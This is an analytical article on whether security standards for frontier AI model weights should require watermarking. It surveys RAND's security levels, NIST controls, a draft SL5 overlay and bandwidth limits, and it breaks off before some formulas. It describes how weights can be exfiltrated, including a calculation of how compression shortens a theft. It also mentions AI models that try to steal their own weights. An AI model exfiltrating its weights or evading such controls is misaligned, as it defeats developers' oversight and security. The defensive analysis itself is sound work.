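# Should security standards for frontier AI weights include model watermarking?

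## What model watermarking is and what a weight-security standard contains

Model watermarking hides a signal in an AI model so that its owner can recognise the model later, for instance after someone has stolen it. Most research treats it as a way to protect intellectual property. Companies that build the most capable models also follow security standards, or write their own, to prevent theft, and people disagree about whether these standards should include watermarking. The question requires knowledge of both security standards and marking techniques, which have confusingly similar names, and the two fields seldom overlap.

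### Weights, and why a theft is final

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a huge body of text. A comparatively short program then uses them to turn a prompt into an answer, so anyone who has the weights can run the model.

The standard account of why thieves would want model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which compares the cost of making a model with the cost of using one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the training costs, the data collection and the research. The thief then needs only computers to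 run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Security engineers call the unauthorised copying of weights exfiltration, and the owner cannot reverse it. The word "theft" is slightly misleading, since the owner still has the original and the police have no object to recover. Whoever holds the stolen copy can make many more copies. The stolen model runs without any contact with its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off or apply any monitoring it uses for its own customers. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

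Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Their size helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. Once a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies.

### Five techniques and one leak

Suppose a developer keeps the same model in three places. The original is on the cluster where the developer trained it. A cloud company runs a second copy to serve customers, and a bank runs a third on its own servers under contract. The weights then appear on a public website.

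*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model. An employee of a business partner with early access had made it public.

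The developer in the example wants to know whether the file is its model and, if so, which of the three copies leaked. What it can learn depends on the technique it used.

A weight watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately places in the model's weights or behaviour. In notation adapted from Xu and colleagues, an embedding function takes a model *M* and a payload *f* and returns a marked model, *M′* = Embed(*M*, *f*). Later, an extraction function recovers a payload from a suspect model, *f̂* = Extract(*M′*), and the owner checks whether *f̂* matches *f*. Some methods encode the payload as bits in the weights. Others train in a backdoor, so that the model gives an odd, prearranged response to a secret input. After a leak, the developer needs the file to read bits out of the weights, but it can test for a backdoor by sending the secret input to the suspect model, even if the thief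 keeps the file private and sells access through a website. With either method, if all three copies carry the same watermark, the developer learns that the leaked model is its own but not whether the cluster, the cloud company or the bank lost it.

With a per-copy mark, the developer gives each copy its own payload, say *f₁* for the cluster, *f₂* for the cloud company and *f₃* for the bank. If the leaked file yields *f₃*, the bank's copy leaked. The mark doesn't show who took it, because it is the same whether the culprit was one of, say, forty people with access at the bank or an outsider who broke in. Establishing which copy leaked, from where, when and by whom also takes access logs and ordinary investigation, but the mark greatly reduces the number of logs to read.

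An intrinsic fingerprint consists of peculiarities that a model acquires in training, so the developer needs no preparation and can look for it for the first time after a leak. The developer can compare the suspect model with the original by its weights, its internal activity on given inputs, its answers to a fixed set of questions, or its reactions to inputs designed to provoke a distinctive response. Three identical copies have identical peculiarities, so the fingerprint can show who owns the model but not which copy leaked. If the bank had trained its copy further on its own documents, however, the changes might identify that copy.

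An output watermark is a signal in the text or images a model produces that lets people recognise them as generated. In text, it usually works by shifting the model's next-token probabilities to create a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find. If the software around the model makes that shift, a thief who takes only the weights does not take the watermark. Researchers have also trained such signals into the weights, so a stolen copy still produces them. But the thief's watermarked text looks the same as text generated by the developer's paying customers. It is evidence of theft only if it comes from a service that is not authorised to offer the model, and even that service might be reselling legitimate access. Xu and colleagues class these trained-in signals as text watermarking, even though they are in the weights, because their purpose is still to trace content.

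A digital signature, unlike a watermark, is designed to detect any change to a model file. The developer's software computes a short digest of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is exactly what the developer issued. The bank would use this on delivery day to make sure that nobody had tampered with its copy in transit. After the leak, the signature is nearly useless. If the thief has changed nothing, the matching digest proves that the file is the developer's, but not whose copy leaked, because all three copies have the same digest. If the thief has altered a single number or saved the weights in a compressed format, the check fails and the developer learns only that this is not the file it signed. A weight watermark should survive changes of that kind.

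The literature uses these names inconsistently. Xu and colleagues group inserted and natural features under "model fingerprinting", calling the inserted kind "invasive" and the natural kind "intrinsic". They did so because recent papers had begun to apply "fingerprinting", which used to mean only methods that leave the model unchanged, to backdoor watermarks too. The umbrella term suits a survey of ways to prove ownership, but it is less suited to a debate about security requirements, since a standard can require a developer to insert something, whereas an intrinsic fingerprint is there regardless. From here on, "watermark" and "mark" mean something inserted, and "fingerprint" means something the model has anyway.

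The survey also names five properties by which to judge any of these methods, inserted or natural:

- Effectiveness: the owner can extract the signal and verify it.
- Harmlessness: the model performs about as well as it did before.
- Robustness: the signal outlasts further training, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging with another model, as well as changes to the way the thief queries the model or samples its answers.
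- Stealthiness: an outsider cannot find the signal and strip it out.
- Reliability: unrelated models do not produce the same signal, so the owner does not accuse an innocent party.

### The parts of a security standard

Most serious security standards start from a catalogue of controls, which are specific safeguards. The best-known catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists hundreds of security controls in twenty families, including access control, personnel security, incident response and supply chain. Its companion, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), defines security controls by their purpose, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and to manage security risk. Stealing a model's weights violates their confidentiality.

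Each control has a code. SI-7(15), for example, is the fifteenth enhancement, or add-on, to control 7 in the "System and Information Integrity" family. It covers checking that software is authentic before it runs. Someone can verify whether an organisation does this by asking for the list of approved programs and testing whether an unsigned one will run.

Organisations start from a baseline, a set of controls chosen in advance for a given level of protection, rather than implementing the whole catalogue. NIST publishes three tiers of security baseline, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, where impact means the damage a failure would do. Each tier has a different list of controls. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, while private companies may use the baselines voluntarily. Both then tailor the baseline, adding or dropping controls to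 fit their mission and threats.

When a whole community needs the same tailoring, it can write it down once as an overlay. An overlay can adjust a baseline or specify a set of controls independently, as NIST's *Overlay Overview* explains. Two efforts of this kind concern AI weights directly. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until October 2026, covers model weights, among other components, and proposes an overlay for AI developers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft an overlay for the strictest tier of weight protection. They chose the format partly because it shows only the differences from existing baselines, so a company that already follows NIST can see what is new. Under their draft, the computers with direct access to the weights sit in isolated enclaves that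 run only tested and signed code (SI-7(15)), and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other safeguard fails.

Finally, an assessor checks whether the controls are in place and work. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards found four elements critical to compliance: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A watermarking requirement would need the same support. It would also have to be specific enough to test, such as "Every copy outside the training cluster carries a distinct mark, and the developer can read it back on request," rather than "Developers should consider watermarking."

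### RAND's five security levels

NIST's tiers depend on how much harm a failure would do. A different scale, from RAND's 2024 report, has become common for AI weights. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

The attackers come first in the scheme. RAND sorted them into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation and the position from which it starts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reproduce the definitions:

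| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider already has access | SL3 |
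| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

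OC3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part.

To decide which measures each level should contain, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The vectors include guessed passwords, unpatched software, bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the vector it defends against, meaning a score above 1. Eight vectors appeared infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for a state, so the defences against them enter only at SL4 or SL5.

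Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers only and monitors copies across its network. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricted software interfaces that let staff work with the weights but make them hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the store, and SL5 puts the store on a completely isolated network. RAND words its claims more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder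 an OC5 operation.

RAND also warned that its levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it excluded planning for what happens after a theft. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to write a full standard for SL5, which they want AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel set of levels for research insights, but the older names are still widely used.

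### Three views on marking

The strictest view is that a weight-security standard should include only measures that prevent or detect theft, and a watermark does not stop anyone from copying a file. Others hold that identifying which copy leaked is itself a security goal, so a standard should include marks that make stolen weights traceable. A third group sees watermarking as a way to prove ownership and enforce licences, and would leave it to contracts and courts.

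## What current standards and developer frameworks say about marking weights

NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes one, SI-20 "Tainting", that a weight watermark could satisfy. Organisations decide for themselves whether to adopt it, and Thiergart and colleagues left it out of their draft standard for the strictest tier of weight protection, a detailed document written specifically for frontier AI. Both supporters and opponents of including marks in a standard can therefore cite an existing document.

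How much an omission proves depends on the reason for it. The drafters may have considered marks and rejected them, or nobody may have raised the subject. They may also have limited their work to other areas, such as buildings and hardware, which implies nothing about the value of marks. A search for "watermark" finds nothing in any of these cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to read how the drafters described their scope. Neither NIST's text for SI-20 nor the SL5 draft contains a rejection of marks.

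### SI-20, NIST's control for tainted data

NIST added SI-20, a control called "Tainting", to the fifth revision of its catalogue of security controls in 2020. An organisation that adopts SI-20 embeds data or capabilities in chosen systems so that it can "determine if organizational data has been exfiltrated or improperly removed from the organization" (*SI-20 Tainting*, republished by Open Security Architecture with NIST's discussion).

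NIST's simplest example is an internal database that includes a few invented names and email addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to those addresses, so if a message arrives at one, the organisation knows that the sender has the database without authorisation and that the message may carry malicious code. NIST also suggests putting false or steganographic data (information hidden inside other information) into files, so that the organisation can later find them by searching public sources. A more active approach is to embed software that can "call home" after a theft, which alerts the organisation and may reveal where the data is and how it got out.

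The steganographic example is close to a watermark that stores bits in the weights. A backdoor watermark also fits, since a prearranged response to a secret input is a capability the developer embedded. But NIST had databases and files in mind rather than models, and some of its examples don't transfer well. A thief who uses a stolen mailing list unintentionally sends evidence to the owner, whereas a watermark produces evidence only once the developer suspects a particular file or service and tests it. A plain file of weights also can't contact the developer, because it contains no instructions of its own.

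SI-20 also currently requires less than supporters of per-copy marks want. The organisation only has to find out whether its data has left. In the earlier example, one watermark shared by the cluster, the cloud company and the bank would be enough for that. NIST mentions the data's location and route only in its discussion, as things that an active method might reveal.

The words "from the organization" cause a further difficulty. The developer gave the bank its copy, so a leak of that copy would be from the bank, not from the developer's systems. NIST's discussion mentions information that an organisation holds on behalf of others, so the bank could apply SI-20 to the weights in its care. It would then have to embed a mark itself or rely on one that the developer had embedded before delivery.

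The catalogue has a separate control for preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), which covers measures such as traffic analysis, disconnecting unneeded network interfaces, and regular tests in which the organisation tries to get data out of its own systems. Those measures work before or during a theft, while SI-20 works afterwards. SI-20 is still a form of detection, and Open Security Architecture, a site that matches NIST's controls to other rulebooks, appears to class it that way. Its unofficial matches for SI-20 include Article 10(1) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, part of the detection article in a law on the IT security of financial firms. If SI-20 is a detection control, even a standard limited to preventing and detecting theft could include a mark that reveals an unnoticed theft.

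### An optional control

SI-20 is mandatory only where a baseline, an overlay or a contract includes it. FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, publishes the catalogue with a label on each control that belongs to one of its baselines. SI-20 has no label on FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* page, and FedRAMP adds no guidance on how to apply it. Other controls on the page do have labels, such as those for checking software signatures before installation (Class D) and for managing and retaining information (Classes B, C and D).

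The low, moderate and high baselines (NIST 2020, updated December 2020) probably leave out SI-20 as well. *SI-20*, a reference card from the security company UpGuard, leaves the baseline field empty and rates the severity of the risk as low. A vendor's summary isn't strong evidence, but it agrees with FedRAMP's labels.

The missing label doesn't mean FedRAMP rejected tainting, since none of the seven controls from SI-17 to SI-23 has one on FedRAMP's page. One of them, information fragmentation (SI-23), involves splitting information up and storing the pieces on different systems. That should make theft harder, but FedRAMP's baselines don't require it either. So FedRAMP can't have been sorting controls simply by whether they prevent a theft or reveal one.

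The NIST and FedRAMP baselines are also minimums for government information systems in general. Few of those systems hold a single file as valuable as a frontier model's weights, so the baselines are a poor guide to what NIST and FedRAMP would choose for frontier weights.

### Decoys in NIST's rules for contractors

NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), a public draft, sets stricter requirements for some of the federal information that contractors hold. It covers "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, when that information belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. Two of its measures resemble tainting because they also rely on planting something for the attacker.

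One measure is the decoy, a component built to be attacked. For weights, it might be a worthless file named after an unreleased model, on a server that no employee has reason to open. Anyone who touches the file sets off an alarm while still inside the network, so the developer may have time to protect the real weights. A watermark, by contrast, is in the real weights and helps only after they have been stolen. The other measure is concealment and misdirection, which includes disguising systems to make the right target harder for an attacker to find.

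The draft also labels each requirement with its intended effect on the attacker. It labels isolating system components "preclude", "impede" and "limit", but decoys only "expose" and "limit". NIST was therefore willing to write a requirement whose main effect is to reveal an attacker, and a supporter of marking could cite that as a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because a decoy also draws the attacker away from the real systems and lets the defender study the attack while it is under way.

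NIST published the final version of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) in May 2026, replacing the 2021 edition. A developer's weights are ordinarily its own property, not federal information, so these requirements would apply to the weights only in special cases. The requirements are more useful as a source of wording than as rules that frontier developers already have to follow.

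### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues have written the closest thing to a full list of controls for frontier weights. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but being thanked doesn't imply endorsement.

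The draft takes 43 controls from ten families of NIST's catalogue. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine the supply chain, and five the integrity family to which SI-20 belongs. Those five are:

| Control | Subject | Use in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | Protection against malicious code | Treats poisoned training data and jailbreak attempts as malicious code |
| SI-3(10) | Analysis of malicious code | Keeps samples of such material to improve detection |
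| SI-7(9) | Checking the start-up process | AI chips verify that they have started with authorised firmware |
| SI-7(10) | Protection of start-up firmware | AI chips reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature |
| SI-7(15) | Code authentication | AI chips run only signed code |

All five deal with something harmful coming in or running. The list omits SI-20, which deals with something valuable that has gone out. Thiergart and colleagues don't mention watermarks or fingerprints for weights elsewhere in the draft either. They do mention steganography, but as something to watch for in outgoing traffic because an attacker could use it to smuggle data out, whereas under SI-20 the defender would use it.

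The draft gives every AI chip in the isolated enclaves its own identity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to prove to other machines which chip it is and what firmware it is running. Employees have sensitivity levels from 1 to 5, and anyone without the highest level needs an escort in the protected areas, who logs what they do. The copies of the weights have no comparable identity. If two enclaves held the same model and one copy leaked, an investigator would have good records of people and machines but couldn't tell from the leaked file which enclave's records to check.

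One control in the draft, SR-6, covers reviews of suppliers. NIST's discussion of it, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in full, suggests checking public sources for signs of stolen information or counterfeits. Their own guidance applies this search to suppliers but doesn't extend it to the developer's weights, where a mark would help confirm that a model found this way was the developer's.

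#### Why the omission is weak evidence

The task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what companies can't obtain quickly, such as buildings, chips with new security features and a vetted workforce. Chip makers have to design those features years in advance. Companies can add a watermark with software and perhaps some further training, so it wouldn't qualify for this version even if it were useful. Thiergart and colleagues call their document a partial overlay and write that SL5 needs many other controls.

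Still, the draft doesn't apply the lead-time test very strictly. It includes access agreements that staff sign again every year and a rule requiring two people to approve certain operations on the weights, neither of which takes years to introduce. It also goes beyond the usual baselines where there seemed to be a reason, selecting SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), which, like SI-20, have no FedRAMP label. The draft could have included SI-20 as well if it had seemed urgent.

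They also list 17 open questions, 3 in the main text and 14 in an appendix. The questions range from the reliability of private background checks to how much radio shielding a server rack needs, and none is about tracing a stolen copy. When they knowingly leave a subject for later, they tend to say so, as they do for measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to steal their own weights, but they don't mention marking weights. The most likely explanation is that the subject either didn't come up or didn't seem important enough to record.

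Later versions could bring in SI-20 indirectly. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department tier for cloud systems that incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline and CNSSI 1253, which sets out how to choose controls for national security systems. SI-20 won't currently come in through FedRAMP. Thiergart and colleagues cite the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, published six years before SI-20 existed, so only a newer edition could supply it. Otherwise, the task force would have to add it deliberately. An update dated June 4, 2026 still has 43 controls in ten families, which suggests that the task force hadn't added SI-20 by then, although it could have replaced another control with it.

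### RAND's two reports

RAND's 2024 report limits its scope more explicitly, covering only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out planning for the aftermath of a theft, protecting a model against tampering, and preventing misuse through the model's ordinary customer interface. RAND wrote that all of these "play important roles", so leaving them out does not imply that a developer could do without them.

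RAND's exclusion of harm mitigation applies to some uses of a watermark more clearly than others. It applies when a developer already knows about a theft and wants to trace the copy to contain the damage. But if the developer learns of the theft through the watermark, the watermark bears directly on the risk that RAND did study. Citing RAND's scope as a reason to leave watermarks out of a standard would therefore read too much into the text.

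RAND's method, which matches each measure to an attack vector, may matter more than its boundary. The method suits locks, staff vetting and network limits. It is less suited to a measure that takes effect only once a copy is outside, because it doesn't block any particular way in. Evaluating marks by the same method would require adding a further stage to each attack, in which the thief stores, runs, sells or publishes the model.

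Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their 2026 framework for protecting research know-how as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps an organisation work out what protection it would probably need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker. The organisation decides whether to adopt that protection, so the framework neither requires nor forbids marking weights.

Marking does not help when know-how leaves through a conversation, a conference talk or a glance at a screen, because there is no file to mark. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with weights, which a developer can keep together on secured servers. In their approach, an organisation first meets a suitable security level for weights and then adds measures to protect insights. A marking requirement in the weight levels would therefore also apply to organisations that use both scales.

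### A specification for testing watermarks

MPAI, which develops standards for AI-based data coding, has already published a technical specification for neural-network watermarks. *Neural Network Watermarking* V1.0 sets out standard conditions for measuring how a watermarked network performs. The tester fixes the payload size, then measures whether the embedding software can insert the payload without making the network worse at its task and whether a detector can recognise its presence. These tests correspond to harmlessness and effectiveness, two of the properties that Xu and colleagues list.

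Fixing the payload size makes the comparison fair, because hiding one bit is easier than hiding a hundred. The size also determines how many copies a developer can tell apart. A payload of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 copies if the developer reads every bit correctly. A mark that must survive damage needs extra bits for error correction.

The specification describes how to measure watermarks. Whoever writes the security standard would decide whether to require one, and could save some work by citing the specification for the repeatable test that assessors need. Because the specification covers neural networks in general, its settings would still need to be checked on frontier-size models and against a thief who is trying to remove the watermark.

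The texts compare as follows.

| Document | Version | What bears on marks | Position on weight watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control SI-20, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture | Revision 5 (2020) | Embedding data or capabilities to find out whether information has left | Optional; a watermark could satisfy it |
| FedRAMP | Revision 5 baselines | SI-20 appears without a baseline label | Not required |
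| NIST, SP 800-172 | Revision 3, public draft (September 2025) | Decoys, concealment and misdirection | The decoy rule is a partial precedent |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Version 0.1 (March 2026) | 43 controls, without SI-20 | Not mentioned; the draft is a partial overlay |
| RAND, on weights | 2024, revised in June of that year | Planning for harm after a theft is outside the focus | Out of scope as a way to limit harm; the boundary doesn't exclude marks that detect theft |
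| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2026 | Descriptive levels for research know-how | No mandate either way |
| MPAI | Version 1.0 | Standard conditions for measuring watermarks | A way to test marks, with no duty to use them |

### Developers' own frameworks and the laws

These results don't apply to the frameworks that AI developers publish for themselves, which are a different kind of document. RAND describes them as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet, only some of which concern security. Its examples are the 2023 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Those editions are now three years old, and only the current text of a framework shows what a developer promises today.

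A framework of this kind could list marks among the company's safeguards, or it could adopt an outside standard, which might or might not require them. It could also commit the company to withstanding a certain class of attacker, as in RAND's levels. Marks contribute almost nothing to meeting that commitment, because the company meets it only if the attacker fails to get the weights. A developer could therefore reach a higher level without marking any copies.

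If a company's public framework doesn't mention watermarking, that is also weak evidence that the company doesn't use it. RAND accepts that developers base their security plans on information they can't responsibly share with outsiders, and there is good reason to keep a watermark secret, because a thief who learns how it works knows what to look for and remove. A company could announce that it marks its weights but keep the method secret, to deter employees or business partners from leaking them. It could also hide the mark's existence, so that a thief is less likely to search for one.

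RAND sees a drawback in leaving such choices entirely to the company. When a theft could harm the public, policymakers need a way to discuss precautions with the company, and one security team's unusual view of the risks could have consequences far beyond it. For marking weights, this would mean letting an assessor examine the method in confidence while the public framework records only that a method exists.

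Laws and official codes, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, need the same careful reading. A legal duty to "secure" weights wouldn't by itself make a watermark compulsory, since a developer could argue that it had met the duty by preventing theft. Where a law requires developers to write and follow their own security frameworks, a watermark would become binding only once the developer had included it. A law that named a catalogue or an overlay would be easier to interpret, because anyone could check whether the list of required controls included SI-20.

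## The view that only preventing and detecting theft should count

On this view, a weight-security standard should leave out SI-20 and every other form of marking, and require only measures that prevent theft or expose an attack while the developer can still stop it. Nobody prominent in the field seems to have published this argument against marks outright, so the case here is a reconstruction based on how RAND (2024) and the SL5 Task Force built their documents and on what advocates of prevention have chosen to work on.

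Ryan Greenblatt is the closest thing to a named proponent of this view. His *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, proposes limiting the data that leaves a developer's servers so tightly that an intruder with complete control of them still couldn't get the model out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses detection by checking whether a model's answers are ones it would normally have produced. The two works show what a standard limited to prevention and detection would contain, but neither opposes weight watermarks, and the researchers might well support them.

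### Why a mark comes too late

Developers can respond to many security failures by making what was stolen useless, for example by changing a leaked password or revoking a stolen certificate. They can't do this with stolen weights, and the harm can begin before anyone suspects a theft or tests a file for a watermark.

Identifying who leaked a model's weights doesn't reverse the leak. Mistral learned who had leaked its internal model, but that didn't bring the weights back. RAND bases its count of irreversible leaks on two cases, this one and the 2023 leak of a Meta language model.

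This is a good reason to value prevention far above tracing, but it doesn't show that tracing has no value, since people take precautions against the consequences of many things they can't undo. The case for excluding marks altogether also depends on the arguments about effort and false assurance below.

It needs a narrow meaning of "detecting" as well, because a mark can reveal a theft that nobody noticed. The obvious way to narrow it is by time. Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed:

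- A very fast theft is over before anyone can intervene.
- A theft that takes days or weeks gives the incident-response team a chance to notice and step in.
- A theft that takes months or years may leave the thief with a model that has lost its value.

Any working detector forces the thief to either transfer the weights quickly and get caught or transfer them slowly enough to stay hidden, so detection during the transfer is a form of prevention. A watermark that the developer finds on a website six months later can't affect a transfer that has already finished.

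However, a rule that counted only detection during a transfer would exclude a warning that could prevent a later theft. According to RAND, most advanced intruders, such as state hacking groups, stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. If a watermarked copy surfaced during those years, the watermark could alert the developer to an intruder who was still there and might take the next model too.

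### False assurance and limited effort

A watermark stops none of the attackers that define RAND's security levels, so it can't count toward the independent layers of security that RAND requires. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that the weights stay safe when some layers fail. A watermark does nothing to prevent theft when the other layers fail, so a developer with seven other layers and a watermark would still be one layer short of SL5.

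Someone reading a compliance report might not distinguish watermarking from controls that prevent or detect theft. Suppose the SL5 draft gained SI-20 as a forty-fourth control, and a developer that had implemented 30 controls added watermarks and reported 31. Its board and regulator would see progress, but the weights would be as easy to steal as before. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for a gap in another. A count of finished controls hides such gaps. RAND also warns that an overly prescriptive framework may lead an organisation to focus on a predefined list instead of its specific needs.

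The false-assurance argument has some force but applies to almost any checklist. RAND's own benchmarks include measures that don't stop a thief by themselves, such as access logs at SL1, incident reporting at SL2 and a risk register at SL3. A supporter of the view can defend access logs because they help a security team catch an intruder who is still inside. A risk register is harder to defend that way. It helps people decide what to protect next, but information about how an earlier copy got out could do the same. The drafters could also address the problem by stating that marks don't count towards a security level. The argument is therefore stronger against giving credit for marks than against requiring them.

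The other practical objection is that security teams already have too much to do. In a talk titled *Security*, the SL5 draft's lead author estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. This is a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels, and it may be out of date. If it is roughly right, most developers still have to complete their defences against criminal gangs and insiders before they can work on defending against states. RAND generally recommends that developers have mature controls at one level before investing in the next, and notes that costs rise significantly from level to level.

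Nevo, an advocate of weight security who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a large national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It covers hardware, software, personnel and facilities, plus support that applies across assets. Tracing stolen copies isn't one of the headings, though it could fall under software.

Assessors have limited time, and a watermark is harder to check than a limit on outgoing data. An assessor can test the data limit by trying to exceed it. To check a watermark, the assessor needs a secret that the developer wants few people to know, and a way to judge whether the watermark would still be readable after a thief altered the model. Few security assessors are likely to have the expertise for this now.

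The objections about effort and false assurance partly weaken each other. If marks are easy to add and quick to check, they take little time away from other work, but they become a tempting way for developers to show progress. Marks that are hard to check do take time away from other work, but developers are unlikely to choose them as a shortcut.

### The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an example of what this view favours. Its stated objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets, which include the most capable models, the research behind them, and the data going into and out of them. The objectives don't include identifying a stolen copy.

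The clearest example is the hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues place it under SC-7(10) and intend it to prevent a theft "even if attempts go undetected". Most other controls can fail because someone misses an alarm or trusts the wrong employee. The limit still works after such a mistake, because an intruder who controls the enclave's software can't make the hardware send data any faster.

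The approach works only if a model is much larger than the results people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues state this as an assumption and call for different controls wherever it doesn't hold. They also suggest keeping outgoing data small by putting systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the same enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out summaries of results.

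The draft doesn't specify the limit, which is to be set according to the model's size and the threats the developer faces. Setting it is difficult because a thief can compress the model before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which takes up 2.88×10¹³ bits. At a limit of about 91,000 bits a second, the full copy would take ten years to send. If the thief could compress the copy to 1/32 of its size, as the paper assumes, sending it at the same rate would take less than four months. To make the compressed copy take ten years, the limit would have to be about 2,900 bits a second, a small fraction of the speed of a dial-up modem.

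A low limit also hinders the developer. Larger transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. RAND's experts had already disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

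#### Limits for a public service

The draft does not cover the hardest case, because the network it describes has no publicly accessible parts. A developer that sells access to a model must send answers to customers all day, and an attacker can try to use that traffic to steal the weights. Greenblatt's proposal is aimed at this problem.

He suggests keeping the strong model in an inner data centre and running a weaker one in an outer data centre. The developer trains the weaker model to imitate the strong one and accepts that someone might steal it. Since the weaker model can predict much of what the strong one will write, the inner data centre needs to send only enough information to correct the predictions. The outer data centre then reconstructs the full answer and sends it to the customer. Customers' prompts travel inwards, so they don't count towards the outgoing allowance.

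Greenblatt's optimistic figure is 0.1 bits per token of the answer, and he thinks a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, those two guesses give 1.8×10¹¹ bits of outgoing data. Even the copy shrunk to 1/32 takes up 9×10¹¹ bits, so a thief who took over all the outgoing traffic for the model's whole commercial life would get only a fifth of the file.

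That calculation combines favourable guesses from one source with a model size from another, so it shows only that the idea could work. Greenblatt gave a chance of about 25% that his proposal could protect weights fairly cheaply against any thief who doesn't break physical security, and about 60% that limiting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He also wrote that he wasn't a security expert and that experts hadn't reviewed the post. The limit would protect a cheap, heavily used model less well, because such a model sends out far more data relative to its size. About two years later, Rinberg returned to the idea in a paper with Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr and others.

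### What bandwidth and detection do to a thief's chances

Brown and colleagues provide a simple way to compare defences. In their model, an attacker has already broken into the servers of a public AI service and is sending the weights out over the network. The attack succeeds if the whole copy leaves before the developer notices. Two formulas describe it:

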